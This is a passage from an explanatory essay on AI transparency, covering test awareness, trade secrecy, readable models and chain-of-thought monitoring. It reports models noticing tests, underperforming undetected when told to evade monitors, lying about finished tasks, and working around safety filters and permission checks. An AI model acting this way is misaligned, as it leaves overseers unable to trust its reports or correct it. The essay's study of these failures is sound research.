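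At least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to behave better when it notices a test, since it misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed its internal signal for noticing one. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing there is real.

Testers can check whether a model writes that it is being tested, but many models don't write it down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. In each one they found a direction in the activations that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Choosing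 the best layer inflates the AUC, and the direction may partly reflect the style of the prompts. Still, when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "test" side, the models they tried generally mentioned tests more often, so the direction does have some connection to testing.

Anthropic found much the same in a more capable model. Claude Opus 4.6 said less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested it could often tell even when it didn't say so, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

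Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300,000 of three million clean tests provide evidence, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, or up to 10,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests will lower the bound.

### Better tests, and watching after release

Defenders of testing can reply that this shows only that the tests were bad. A company can replay real tasks, as OpenAI did, or take a real conversation, delete the model's last reply and have a new model write another. It can also check whether its tests look artificial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic, and finds similar rates except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. The report adds that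 a model's not mentioning a test is no evidence that it is unaware of one.

Replaying conversations is of limited help. Li and colleagues deleted and rewrote up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but models' scores still depended on who had written the original. They recommend a modest step, publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of artificial tests because it uses real cases, and it can cover more of them than any test programme could. Medicine relies on it too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, collects reports of harm and can order recalls.

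AI companies now monitor some use of their models. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misbehaviour, including when outside customers use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks turned off. Discovering this did not require anyone to understand the model's weights. It happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was always trying to finish the user's task.

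But a monitor counts only the failures it can recognise. Anthropic found its model unusually good at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring also catches failures only after they happen, which is acceptable for a bad translation but not for the release of a dangerous virus, because recalling the system would not undo the harm.

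Rost thinks that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of a model that adjusts its behaviour when tested. That seems too pessimistic given what researchers found inside Sonnet 4.5, but Rost is right that an inspector with white-box access may be fooled too.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

One working computer virus shows that a model can write one, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the tester asked badly, left out a tool the model needed, or gave up too early. The 3/*n* bound doesn't help, because it covers only the way the tester asked.

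Li and colleagues encountered this while measuring how well models recognize tests. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but it did so about nine times out of ten when asked where the same transcripts came from. A researcher who had asked only the first question would have concluded that the model couldn't recognize tests.

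A model may also fail at something it can do, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when a prompt hinted at a harmful purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform on tests without being caught. This is weaker evidence than if Astra had chosen to do so without being told, but it means a poor score can no longer establish that a capability is missing.

### Where results are enough

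Testing alone is a reasonable standard for a program that reads X-rays for signs of one disease. The program handles the same kind of image in the trial as in the clinic, a later diagnosis usually shows whether it was right, and a hospital can compare it with its own radiologists and stop using it if it does worse. Speech recognition and film recommendations are even easier cases, since users notice most mistakes and the mistakes do little harm. If the black box is more accurate, insisting on a readable model in these cases would reduce accuracy for no obvious gain.

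For loans and bail, testing is necessary but not enough. It can reveal unequal treatment, but it can't show a refused applicant which rule led to her refusal. It also can't use outcomes to identify a wrongful refusal, because someone refused a loan or bail never gets the chance to repay the loan or return for trial.

Testing alone is weakest as a standard for a general-purpose agent that can recognise tests and could do serious harm in a single failure. Its developers can't list every situation it will meet, run a trillion tests, or wait for monitoring to reveal the first disaster. Tests are still useful, because a model that fails them is plainly not ready. But a model that passes may have behaved well because it was safe or because it noticed the test, and developers need evidence other than the score to tell which.

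## The case for keeping models secret

Evidence beyond a test score has to come from inside the company, such as the model's weights, its full reasoning text or its training records. Developers usually keep these secret. They give five main reasons: protecting their investment, preventing theft of the weights, preventing misuse, stopping people from gaming a model that judges them, and protecting the privacy of people in the training data.

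### What makes something a trade secret

American and European law define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The bank's three-question decision tree could qualify if rival lenders would profit from knowing it and the bank limits who can see it.

A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention, and in return lets them stop everyone else from using it for about 20 years, including people who come up with it independently. A trade secret can last forever, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing alone. If the bank publishes its tree, the tree loses its value as a secret, so it no longer meets the definition and any lender may use it, even if the bank later takes the page down. A model often can't be patented instead, because patent law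 excludes abstract mathematical methods.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what AI developers want to protect, including weights, architecture (how a network's parts fit together), training methods and data. It cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company with two years of unpublished improvements needs one-eighth as much computing as a rival using the old methods. Publishing the improvements would give the rival the same saving without the research, which is a serious reason to keep methods secret.

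### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in a 2020 paper. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm.

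In September 2024 OpenAI began to hide reasoning text as well. Its o1 model reasoned at length before answering, but users saw only a model-written summary. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company cites user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. It wanted to search the text for signs that the model was manipulating users, so it had to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. It didn't want customers to read the unpolished version. Hiding the text may therefore keep it more informative for an inspector, but outsiders gain nothing if OpenAI is the only inspector. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that developers had to pay for reasoning text they couldn't see.

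*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclose. The companies revealed least about the data and computing used in training and about how people use the models after release. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests, and none adequately reported how far the tests overlapped with the training data. IBM disclosed far more than the rest, and companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. A company can evidently stay in business without this much secrecy, though IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model.

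The leading developers' reports from September 2026 fit the pattern. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Its report devotes about a page to training and nearly fifty to assessing whether the model behaves as intended. OpenAI introduces Astra's training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

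### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of what a model does without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. A rival could copy the small mortgage network with two units using only eight applications, one for each combination of answers. Nobody could send a language model every possible prompt, but the weaker model can generalise from the examples it gets.

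Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Reasoning text is especially useful for this. The answer to a long maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning shows every step, and a weaker model can learn from each one.

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

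The NSA, CISA and FBI then made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and describes the extraction of reasoning text as one of the more advanced tactics. Later that September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Rivals may also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks.

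All the accusers have an interest in the matter, and some details are inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until late September 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the accusations don't establish how much distillation contributed to China's AI industry as a whole. Still, anyone who runs thousands of false accounts to collect a model's outputs must think they are worth having. If the accusations are even roughly right, OpenAI had a sound commercial reason to hide o1's reasoning.

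Distillation is a much weaker reason for hiding weights or training records, since a rival can distill a model without either. Measures against distillation can also interfere with honest testing. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An independent tester who sends thousands of odd prompts from a new account looks a lot like a distiller and could unknowingly measure altered answers. Willison drew attention to a similar measure by Anthropic, which had limited Claude Fable 5's help with building advanced language models in a way that users could not see.

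### Theft and misuse

A developer can't get a model's weights back once they are stolen. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing the weights gives everyone that ability.

When Sutskever spoke in 2023, this worry was mostly about future models, but it now applies to current ones. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company encrypts its saved copies of the model. For a model like this, the danger of misuse is a better reason to withhold the weights than any commercial one.

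The risk of misuse is hardly a reason to keep most of the systems that make decisions about people secret. Nobody could attack a power station with a bank's decision tree or with COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. These systems have a lot of authority but little of the capability that misuse depends on.

Developers also have some reason to keep details of their safeguards secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that leaked details could help people get around the safeguards, and that developers hold versions of their models without any. But a company can disclose how many people use its model, or how it tested for bias, without helping attackers.

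### Gaming and privacy

Suppose the bank publishes its three questions. Applicant B now knows that she needs savings equal to twelve monthly payments, which in her case is $18,000. If she saves the money, she becomes a safer borrower, which is good for the bank. But if she borrows it from her brother for the week the bank checks her account, she gets approved although she is no safer than before. The bank could prevent this by asking for a year of statements.

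Gaming is therefore a good reason for secrecy when people can easily fake a model's inputs and nobody can check them, as with luggage scanners and fraud detectors. It is a poor reason when people can get a better result only by deserving it. Rudin, who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions, has argued that a system people can game was probably badly designed. Secrecy also tends to hide the rules from honest people more than from dishonest ones, because a professional fraudster can submit fifty applications and learn the rules from the results, while most people apply for a mortgage only a few times.

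Evaluators have the same worry about developers. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators often keep their test questions secret because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

Training data raises a different problem, because the people in it may be neither customers nor competitors. Bucknall and colleagues point out that datasets may contain sensitive material or users' posts from a company's other services, and that data protection law may forbid sharing them. This is a strong reason not to publish individual records, but a developer can usually say where its data came from without exposing anyone. For example, Caruana and colleagues described the hospital records behind their pneumonia model without naming any patients.

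### What vendors disclose when a government asks

In practice, companies give slightly different reasons from those on this list. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form that American state and local governments use when they buy AI systems. The form has 23 open questions about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. Vendors fill it in voluntarily, and many of the answers are public. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on several topics.

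The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". 21 forms contained no performance results, and some of the others gave a figure such as 90% accuracy without describing the test.

In the interviews, vendors said they feared competitors would read the forms. One said that because of public-records laws, an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another wouldn't describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Several had built their products on another company's model and couldn't disclose what data it had learned from because they didn't know.

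The study is small, and it relies on vendors' own accounts of their motives. Fear of competitors can explain why a vendor won't describe its methods, but not why more than half of the forms had no performance results, since a competitor can't copy a product from its error rate. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, which gave them a reason to leave out poor results. Vendors also seem to be more open when they feel safe. An official described one that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form against it.

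### What secrecy can hide

Critics object that a company can use the same claim of secrecy to protect an invention or to hide a defect, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that opacity has become a competitive asset for AI companies. She warns that under the EU's AI Act, a company can claim trade-secret protection with very little evidence and use the claim to block access or delay enforcement.

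Bucknall and colleagues take developers' need for privacy seriously, but they also describe less respectable motives for secrecy. A developer may keep its training data secret to avoid copyright claims, which can be expensive. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one lawsuit for $1.5 billion. A developer could also submit one version of a model for evaluation and sell another. Volkswagen did something similar until 2015 with diesel cars, using hidden software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would make a swap easier to detect without revealing anything about the design.

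Secrecy also has a poor record of keeping systems secure. The chipmaker NXP kept secret how its MIFARE Classic chip, which London and other cities used in transport cards, encrypted data. In 2007 and 2008, researchers worked out the method from the chip itself and found it weak enough to let people clone the cards. NXP sued to stop a Dutch university from publishing the details, and lost. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have advised designers to assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

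This advice applies better to safeguards than to weights. It doesn't mean that developers should publish weights, which are more like the key than the lock, since the protection is gone once an attacker has them. A safeguard that fails as soon as people know how it works is weak, and determined attackers will probably find the weakness anyway. A developer with nothing better still has a reason to keep the details from the public for now, but it should let skilled outsiders try to break the safeguard before criminals do.

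Developers can also tell a regulator or an independent evaluator things they don't tell their rivals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends public disclosure, third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, under the motto "trust but verify".

### Which reasons count against an outside inspector

The table compares publication with access for an inspector whom the law or a contract obliges to keep what she sees confidential.

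| Reason | What it counts against publishing | What it counts against showing the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | weights, training methods, full reasoning text | nothing, unless she also works for a rival |
| Theft | weights | copies outside the developer's own machines |
| Misuse | weights of highly capable models, details of safeguards | unsupervised use of versions without safeguards |
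| Gaming | rules that depend on things people can fake | nothing |
| Privacy | individual records | individual records she doesn't need |

The need to protect investment is almost entirely an argument against publishing a model, rather than against letting inspectors see it in confidence. A trade secret survives when its holder shares it with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential, as companies routinely do with employees and lawyers. That duty has to be reliable, which is why the vendors fear public-records laws. Those laws generally exempt trade secrets, but a small firm without lawyers may not want to count on that. Developers can also limit misuse by choosing whom to trust with access. Anthropic already gives vetted people and organisations access to a version of its latest model with looser safeguards. Distillation is no obstacle to inspection either, because an inspector can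 learn a lot from a few thousand pieces of reasoning text and doesn't need 16 million.

One reason to keep models secret is the risk of theft, which grows with every inspector who receives a copy. If each place that holds the weights has a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, giving copies to five inspectors raises the total risk from 1% to nearly 6%. Inspectors can avoid most of the added risk by working on the developer's machines, and special hardware and encryption may eventually protect both the developer and the inspectors.

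Privacy limits what even a trustworthy inspector can read, because the people in the records never agreed to let her see them. She can often use a search tool that shows only whether a particular item is in the data. Bucknall and colleagues think this could help identify copyright violations but is probably not enough to find harmful material that nobody knew to look for. Someone has to read at least a sample of the records to find such material, under rules like those that already apply to hospital auditors.

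A company that wants to hide a defect or an illegal source of data has a reason to keep out every inspector, no matter how discreet they are or where they work. Customers and regulators should give that reason no weight.

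## Does making a model readable make it weaker?

A company with nothing to hide may still choose an opaque model because it expects a readable one to work less well. How much performance it would lose depends on the kind of system. The evidence on this is good for tables of data, thin for language models, and changing quickly for reasoning text.

### A chart without data

In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The announcement included a chart with explainability along the bottom and performance up the side. Deep learning was at the top left, decision trees were at the bottom right, and other methods lay on a slope between them. Many talks and papers have since reproduced the chart as if it were based on measurements.

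It didn't, and Rudin called it fictional when she reprinted it in 2018. The data available in 2016 suggested a much gentler slope. About ten years earlier, the statistician David Hand had compared simple and complex models on a standard collection of public datasets. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of the complex ones.

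The chart was most accurate for photographs and speech, where deep networks had recently overtaken every other method. For tables, such as a bank's loan records, even its ranking of the methods was wrong. For most of the next decade, the best methods for tables were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still ranks boosted trees above deep networks on tables, though the newest neural models now outperform them.

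### Tables of data

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is usually the strongest readable alternative to boosted trees. It is a current version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used on pneumonia records. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, compares EBMs with opaque methods on 51 datasets. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give fuller results from October 2026, with 99 entries. They built one of the ranked models, but they have no obvious stake in how EBMs compare with boosted trees.

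For each dataset, the benchmark measures the gap between a method's error and the lowest error any method achieved. The table gives the average gap over the 51 datasets, so a lower number is better.

| Method | Type | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | readable additive model | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 7.8% | 16.9% |
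| TabM | neural network | 7.7% | 17.0% |
| Linear model | readable weighted sum | – | 34.6% |
| Mitra-v2 | pretrained neural network | – | 8.4% |

The best competitor improved between the two dates, while the older methods did not get worse. The improvement came mainly from networks like Mitra-v2, whose makers train them in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, such a network uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels without further training.

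These gaps imply, very roughly, that CatBoost's error is 5% to 8% lower than an EBM's and Mitra-v2's is about 14% lower. For yes/no outcomes, the benchmark measures error as how far a model's AUC falls short of a perfect 1. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, CatBoost would have about 0.81 and Mitra-v2 about 0.83. A bank would notice that difference over a million loans, but it is far smaller than the slope in DARPA's chart suggests.

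The opaque models do win consistently, however. The benchmark also gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess, where a method rated *d* points higher should win this share of the comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The EBM is rated 1,220, CatBoost 1,389 and Mitra-v2 1,761. At these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 73% of datasets, and Mitra-v2 should beat the EBM on about 96%. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a rival neural model, gives CatBoost almost the same rating, 1,382. On the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number rather than a category, CatBoost should beat the EBM about nine times in ten.

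One reason is that an EBM can represent the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, but not effects that depend on three or more at once. The readable model may be no weaker when such effects don't matter, or when chance limits how well any model can predict, as with the reoffending records and FICO's lending data. A particular bank can't tell from averages over 51 datasets whether either condition holds for its own data.

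A bank should also try more than one readable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall, though for predicting numbers, short formulas found by a search program did about as well, with no statistically significant difference. For yes/no outcomes, the study found no stable ranking below the EBMs, and nothing about a dataset reliably indicated which method would suit it. Programs that search for the smallest good decision tree produced much smaller trees than ordinary ones, at a slight loss of accuracy. Training took about 100 times as long, but the study limited every method to five minutes, so a bank could easily spare the extra time.

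All this assumes that people can read an EBM. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that its curves and heat maps are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what they know about the subject. He replaces each heat map with a simple lopsided hump. On six datasets, the resulting models are about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with pairwise terms. Models that people can follow may therefore be slightly less accurate than the table suggests.

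On tabular data, readable models are only slightly less accurate on average, and sometimes just as accurate, though the gap has grown since 2025. A bank could measure the gap for its own loans by giving two teams the same past loans and the same amount of time, and restricting one team to models that a loan officer can follow. It would then test both teams' models on the next year's borrowers. It should also ask loan officers to predict the restricted team's model's decisions, because if they can't, the model isn't readable.

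### Language models with most of their weights set to zero

No one can write a language model as an additive model, but its makers can try to make it easier to read by giving it fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Ordinary networks are hard to read because they spread concepts over many units, which is difficult when each unit has so few connections.

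The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. One is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

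Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, another registers which kind it is, and a later step copies the kind to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so it relied on those units.

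Reading a circuit also revealed a fault that few testers would have thought to look for. One model determines how many square brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would no longer detect that the list was inside another one. They tested this, and the model failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

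With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but it needs more computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, its readable equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion, and every answer would cost more too.

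The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, but they think the method is unlikely ever to reach the most capable models. Even at the present size, each of the three circuits they explained took about a day of a researcher's work, though they had picked ones that looked simple.

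A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights. In the two-unit mortgage network, no single number represented the rule about addresses. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an explanation of their own, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models used for comparison. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

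A company might get some of the benefit of a readable model while keeping its ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. A sparse model could be used this way to explain only one important behaviour, such as deception. So far the researchers have tried this method on two small tasks with a four-layer model.

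Sparse language models therefore need much more compute than ordinary ones today. Some of the extra compute may be avoidable, since existing software handles scattered weights inefficiently and many units in the sparse models stop working during training. To test this, researchers could train pairs of sparse and ordinary models with ten million, 100 million and a billion nonzero weights, and plot the ratio of compute within each pair. They would also need to test harder tasks than closing quotation marks, because if the circuits for those tasks run to thousands of connections, a sparse model would still not be readable even if it needed less compute.

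### Why hard problems push reasoning into words

When a model reasons in text, the process that makes it capable can also make it readable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many other organisations.

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text one short piece at a time. For each piece, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers. Later pieces can use what the network computed for earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can't return to a low layer unless the model writes something down and reads it back. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a problem needs 300 steps, each depending on the last, the model has to use the text as working memory, writing down intermediate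 results at least twice.

This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code, but models learn to write from human text and tend to use words the way people do. When they cheat on a task, they often write something like "Let's hack" first.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning from those where it only tends to write it out. An inspector can rely much more on the written reasoning for the first kind, because a model that stopped writing would fail. Planning a long cyberattack unnoticed is probably the first kind, but falsely telling a user that a task is finished takes no planning. Even on a hard problem, the model may write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest silently.

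Developers could break the link in several ways. If they reward short reasoning, the model may learn to write in shorthand or leave steps out. If they penalise text that looks bad, it may learn to hide bad intentions rather than drop them. A new design could also let the network pass long chains of reasoning through its activations, without words. Only this last change would create a direct trade-off between readability and capability, because it could make the network faster and more capable.

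### What OpenAI measured in 2025

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how well a second AI model, the monitor, can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning text. They used 13 evaluations. In one, a model faces an impossible coding task, so it must have cheated if its program passes the checks, and the monitor has to detect this. Their score is:

share of real cases the monitor flags × share of innocent cases it clears

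A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning text did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Scores for how easily the model could be monitored rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, with a notable dip in the middle of one. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that hid its next actions, the text shrank, some of what remained was filler such as "Weasel", and the score fell.

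OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a further experiment on model size. The company trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computing as the smallest, and compared them at equal ability on maths, science and coding. A small model that reasons for a long time can match a large one that reasons briefly, and its text is easier to monitor because less of the work happens inside the network. But the small model needs more computing to write the longer text. Using that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer would give slightly better answers but a lower monitoring score. OpenAI calls the sacrifice made by choosing the small model the monitorability tax.

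These results suggest that readable reasoning involved only a small tradeoff in 2025, and almost none for any one model, since reasoning for longer improved both its answers and its score. But OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one clearly didn't fit the trend. OpenAI also ignored waiting time, which matters to customers because the small model reasons for longer.

### Whether the text gives the real reason

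To test whether a model's written reason is the one that determined its answer, researchers usually add something that should influence the model and check whether the written reason mentions it. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.

The test can give a monitor full marks for catching real cases even if it misses a quarter of them. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that guesses among four answers when it has no hint, so it picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D in 80% + (20% × 25%) = 85% of cases. The hint therefore caused 80 of every 85 D answers, or 94%. But researchers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, which proves that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85, or 71%. The test therefore gives full marks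 to any monitor that flags 71% of the D answers.

The results vary with the kind of influence. OpenAI's models scored very low on a test of whether they judge a quarrel differently to please the user. Some also lied about completing a task whose tools were broken, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. A model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to do either.

Guan, Wang and colleagues reply in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that the text doesn't have to be complete. A model that multiplies two long numbers may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can supply this step can still follow the working. This is a fair answer for arithmetic, but it is less reassuring for a loan decision. If a model refuses an applicant because of her old address and leaves that out of its text, a monitor can't supply the reason unless it is already checking for it.

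### Reasoning text in 2026

In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues) found that several leading models wrote reasoning that people could follow and that contained the steps needed to reach the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was also encouraging, because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily use it to mislead a monitor.

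The newest models are less reassuring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the three leading American developers have disclosed. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and says the model can do far more tasks without any reasoning text. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

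*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) discusses two explanations for the change in Astra. A more capable model may need to write less because it makes fewer mistakes along the way. Or Astra may have a looped design, as press reports suggest but OpenAI has not confirmed. A looped network runs each piece of text through the same layers several times before it writes anything. A network with 48 layers and four loops has the depth of one with 192 layers, so it can carry out longer chains of reasoning without writing them out.

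Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation on small looped models with an adjustable number of loops. They gave a model the correct answer to a question, presented as the user's guess, and told it not to mention the factors behind its own answer. They measured how often its reasoning still showed that it had relied on the guess. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight in one model, this rate fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. It fell less on engineering questions and hardly changed on the other five sets of tasks. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

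This is weak evidence against looping as the whole explanation, because the models have at most a few billion weights, eight loops is twice the usual setting for this one, and the ordinary models used for comparison were trained differently. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a similar result for another unusual design, a model that drafts a whole block of text at once and then refines it. That model is about as easy to monitor as its ordinary counterpart, though the researchers suspect that some of its reasoning doesn't appear in the text.

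Some researchers are trying to train models to be easier to monitor, as in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). However, a model may learn only to write what will pass the monitor, so researchers should also test it with hints and impossible tasks that were not used in its training.

It is now unknown how much readable reasoning limits the most capable models. Astra is more capable and harder to monitor than its predecessors, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it could have been as capable without becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI could find out by training two medium-sized models on the same data with the same amount of computing, one with Astra's design and one with an ordinary design, and repeating each run several times. It would compare the models' monitoring scores at equal ability, and their ability when they are not allowed to write any reasoning. If the ordinary model caught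 up by reasoning for longer, OpenAI would know how much extra computing and waiting time readable reasoning requires. If it never caught up, the company would have to choose between a more capable model and one whose reasoning people can check.

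## Does looking inside work on larger models?

If a capable model's reasoning text has become hard to follow, its developers can still let inspectors study its weights and activations. This is of little use unless inspection keeps working as models grow and finds faults that testing misses.

### Olah's curve

Muehlhauser wondered in 2013 whether comparisons between small systems still hold for large ones. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had a more definite idea. According to Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah expects models to become harder to understand as they grow more powerful, then easier, then harder again:

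1. Very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, are easy to read.
2. Somewhat more powerful models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and rely on muddled substitutes.
3. Models closer to human performance have room for the concepts people use, so their parts make more sense.
4. Models well beyond human performance use concepts that are still precise but that people don't have.

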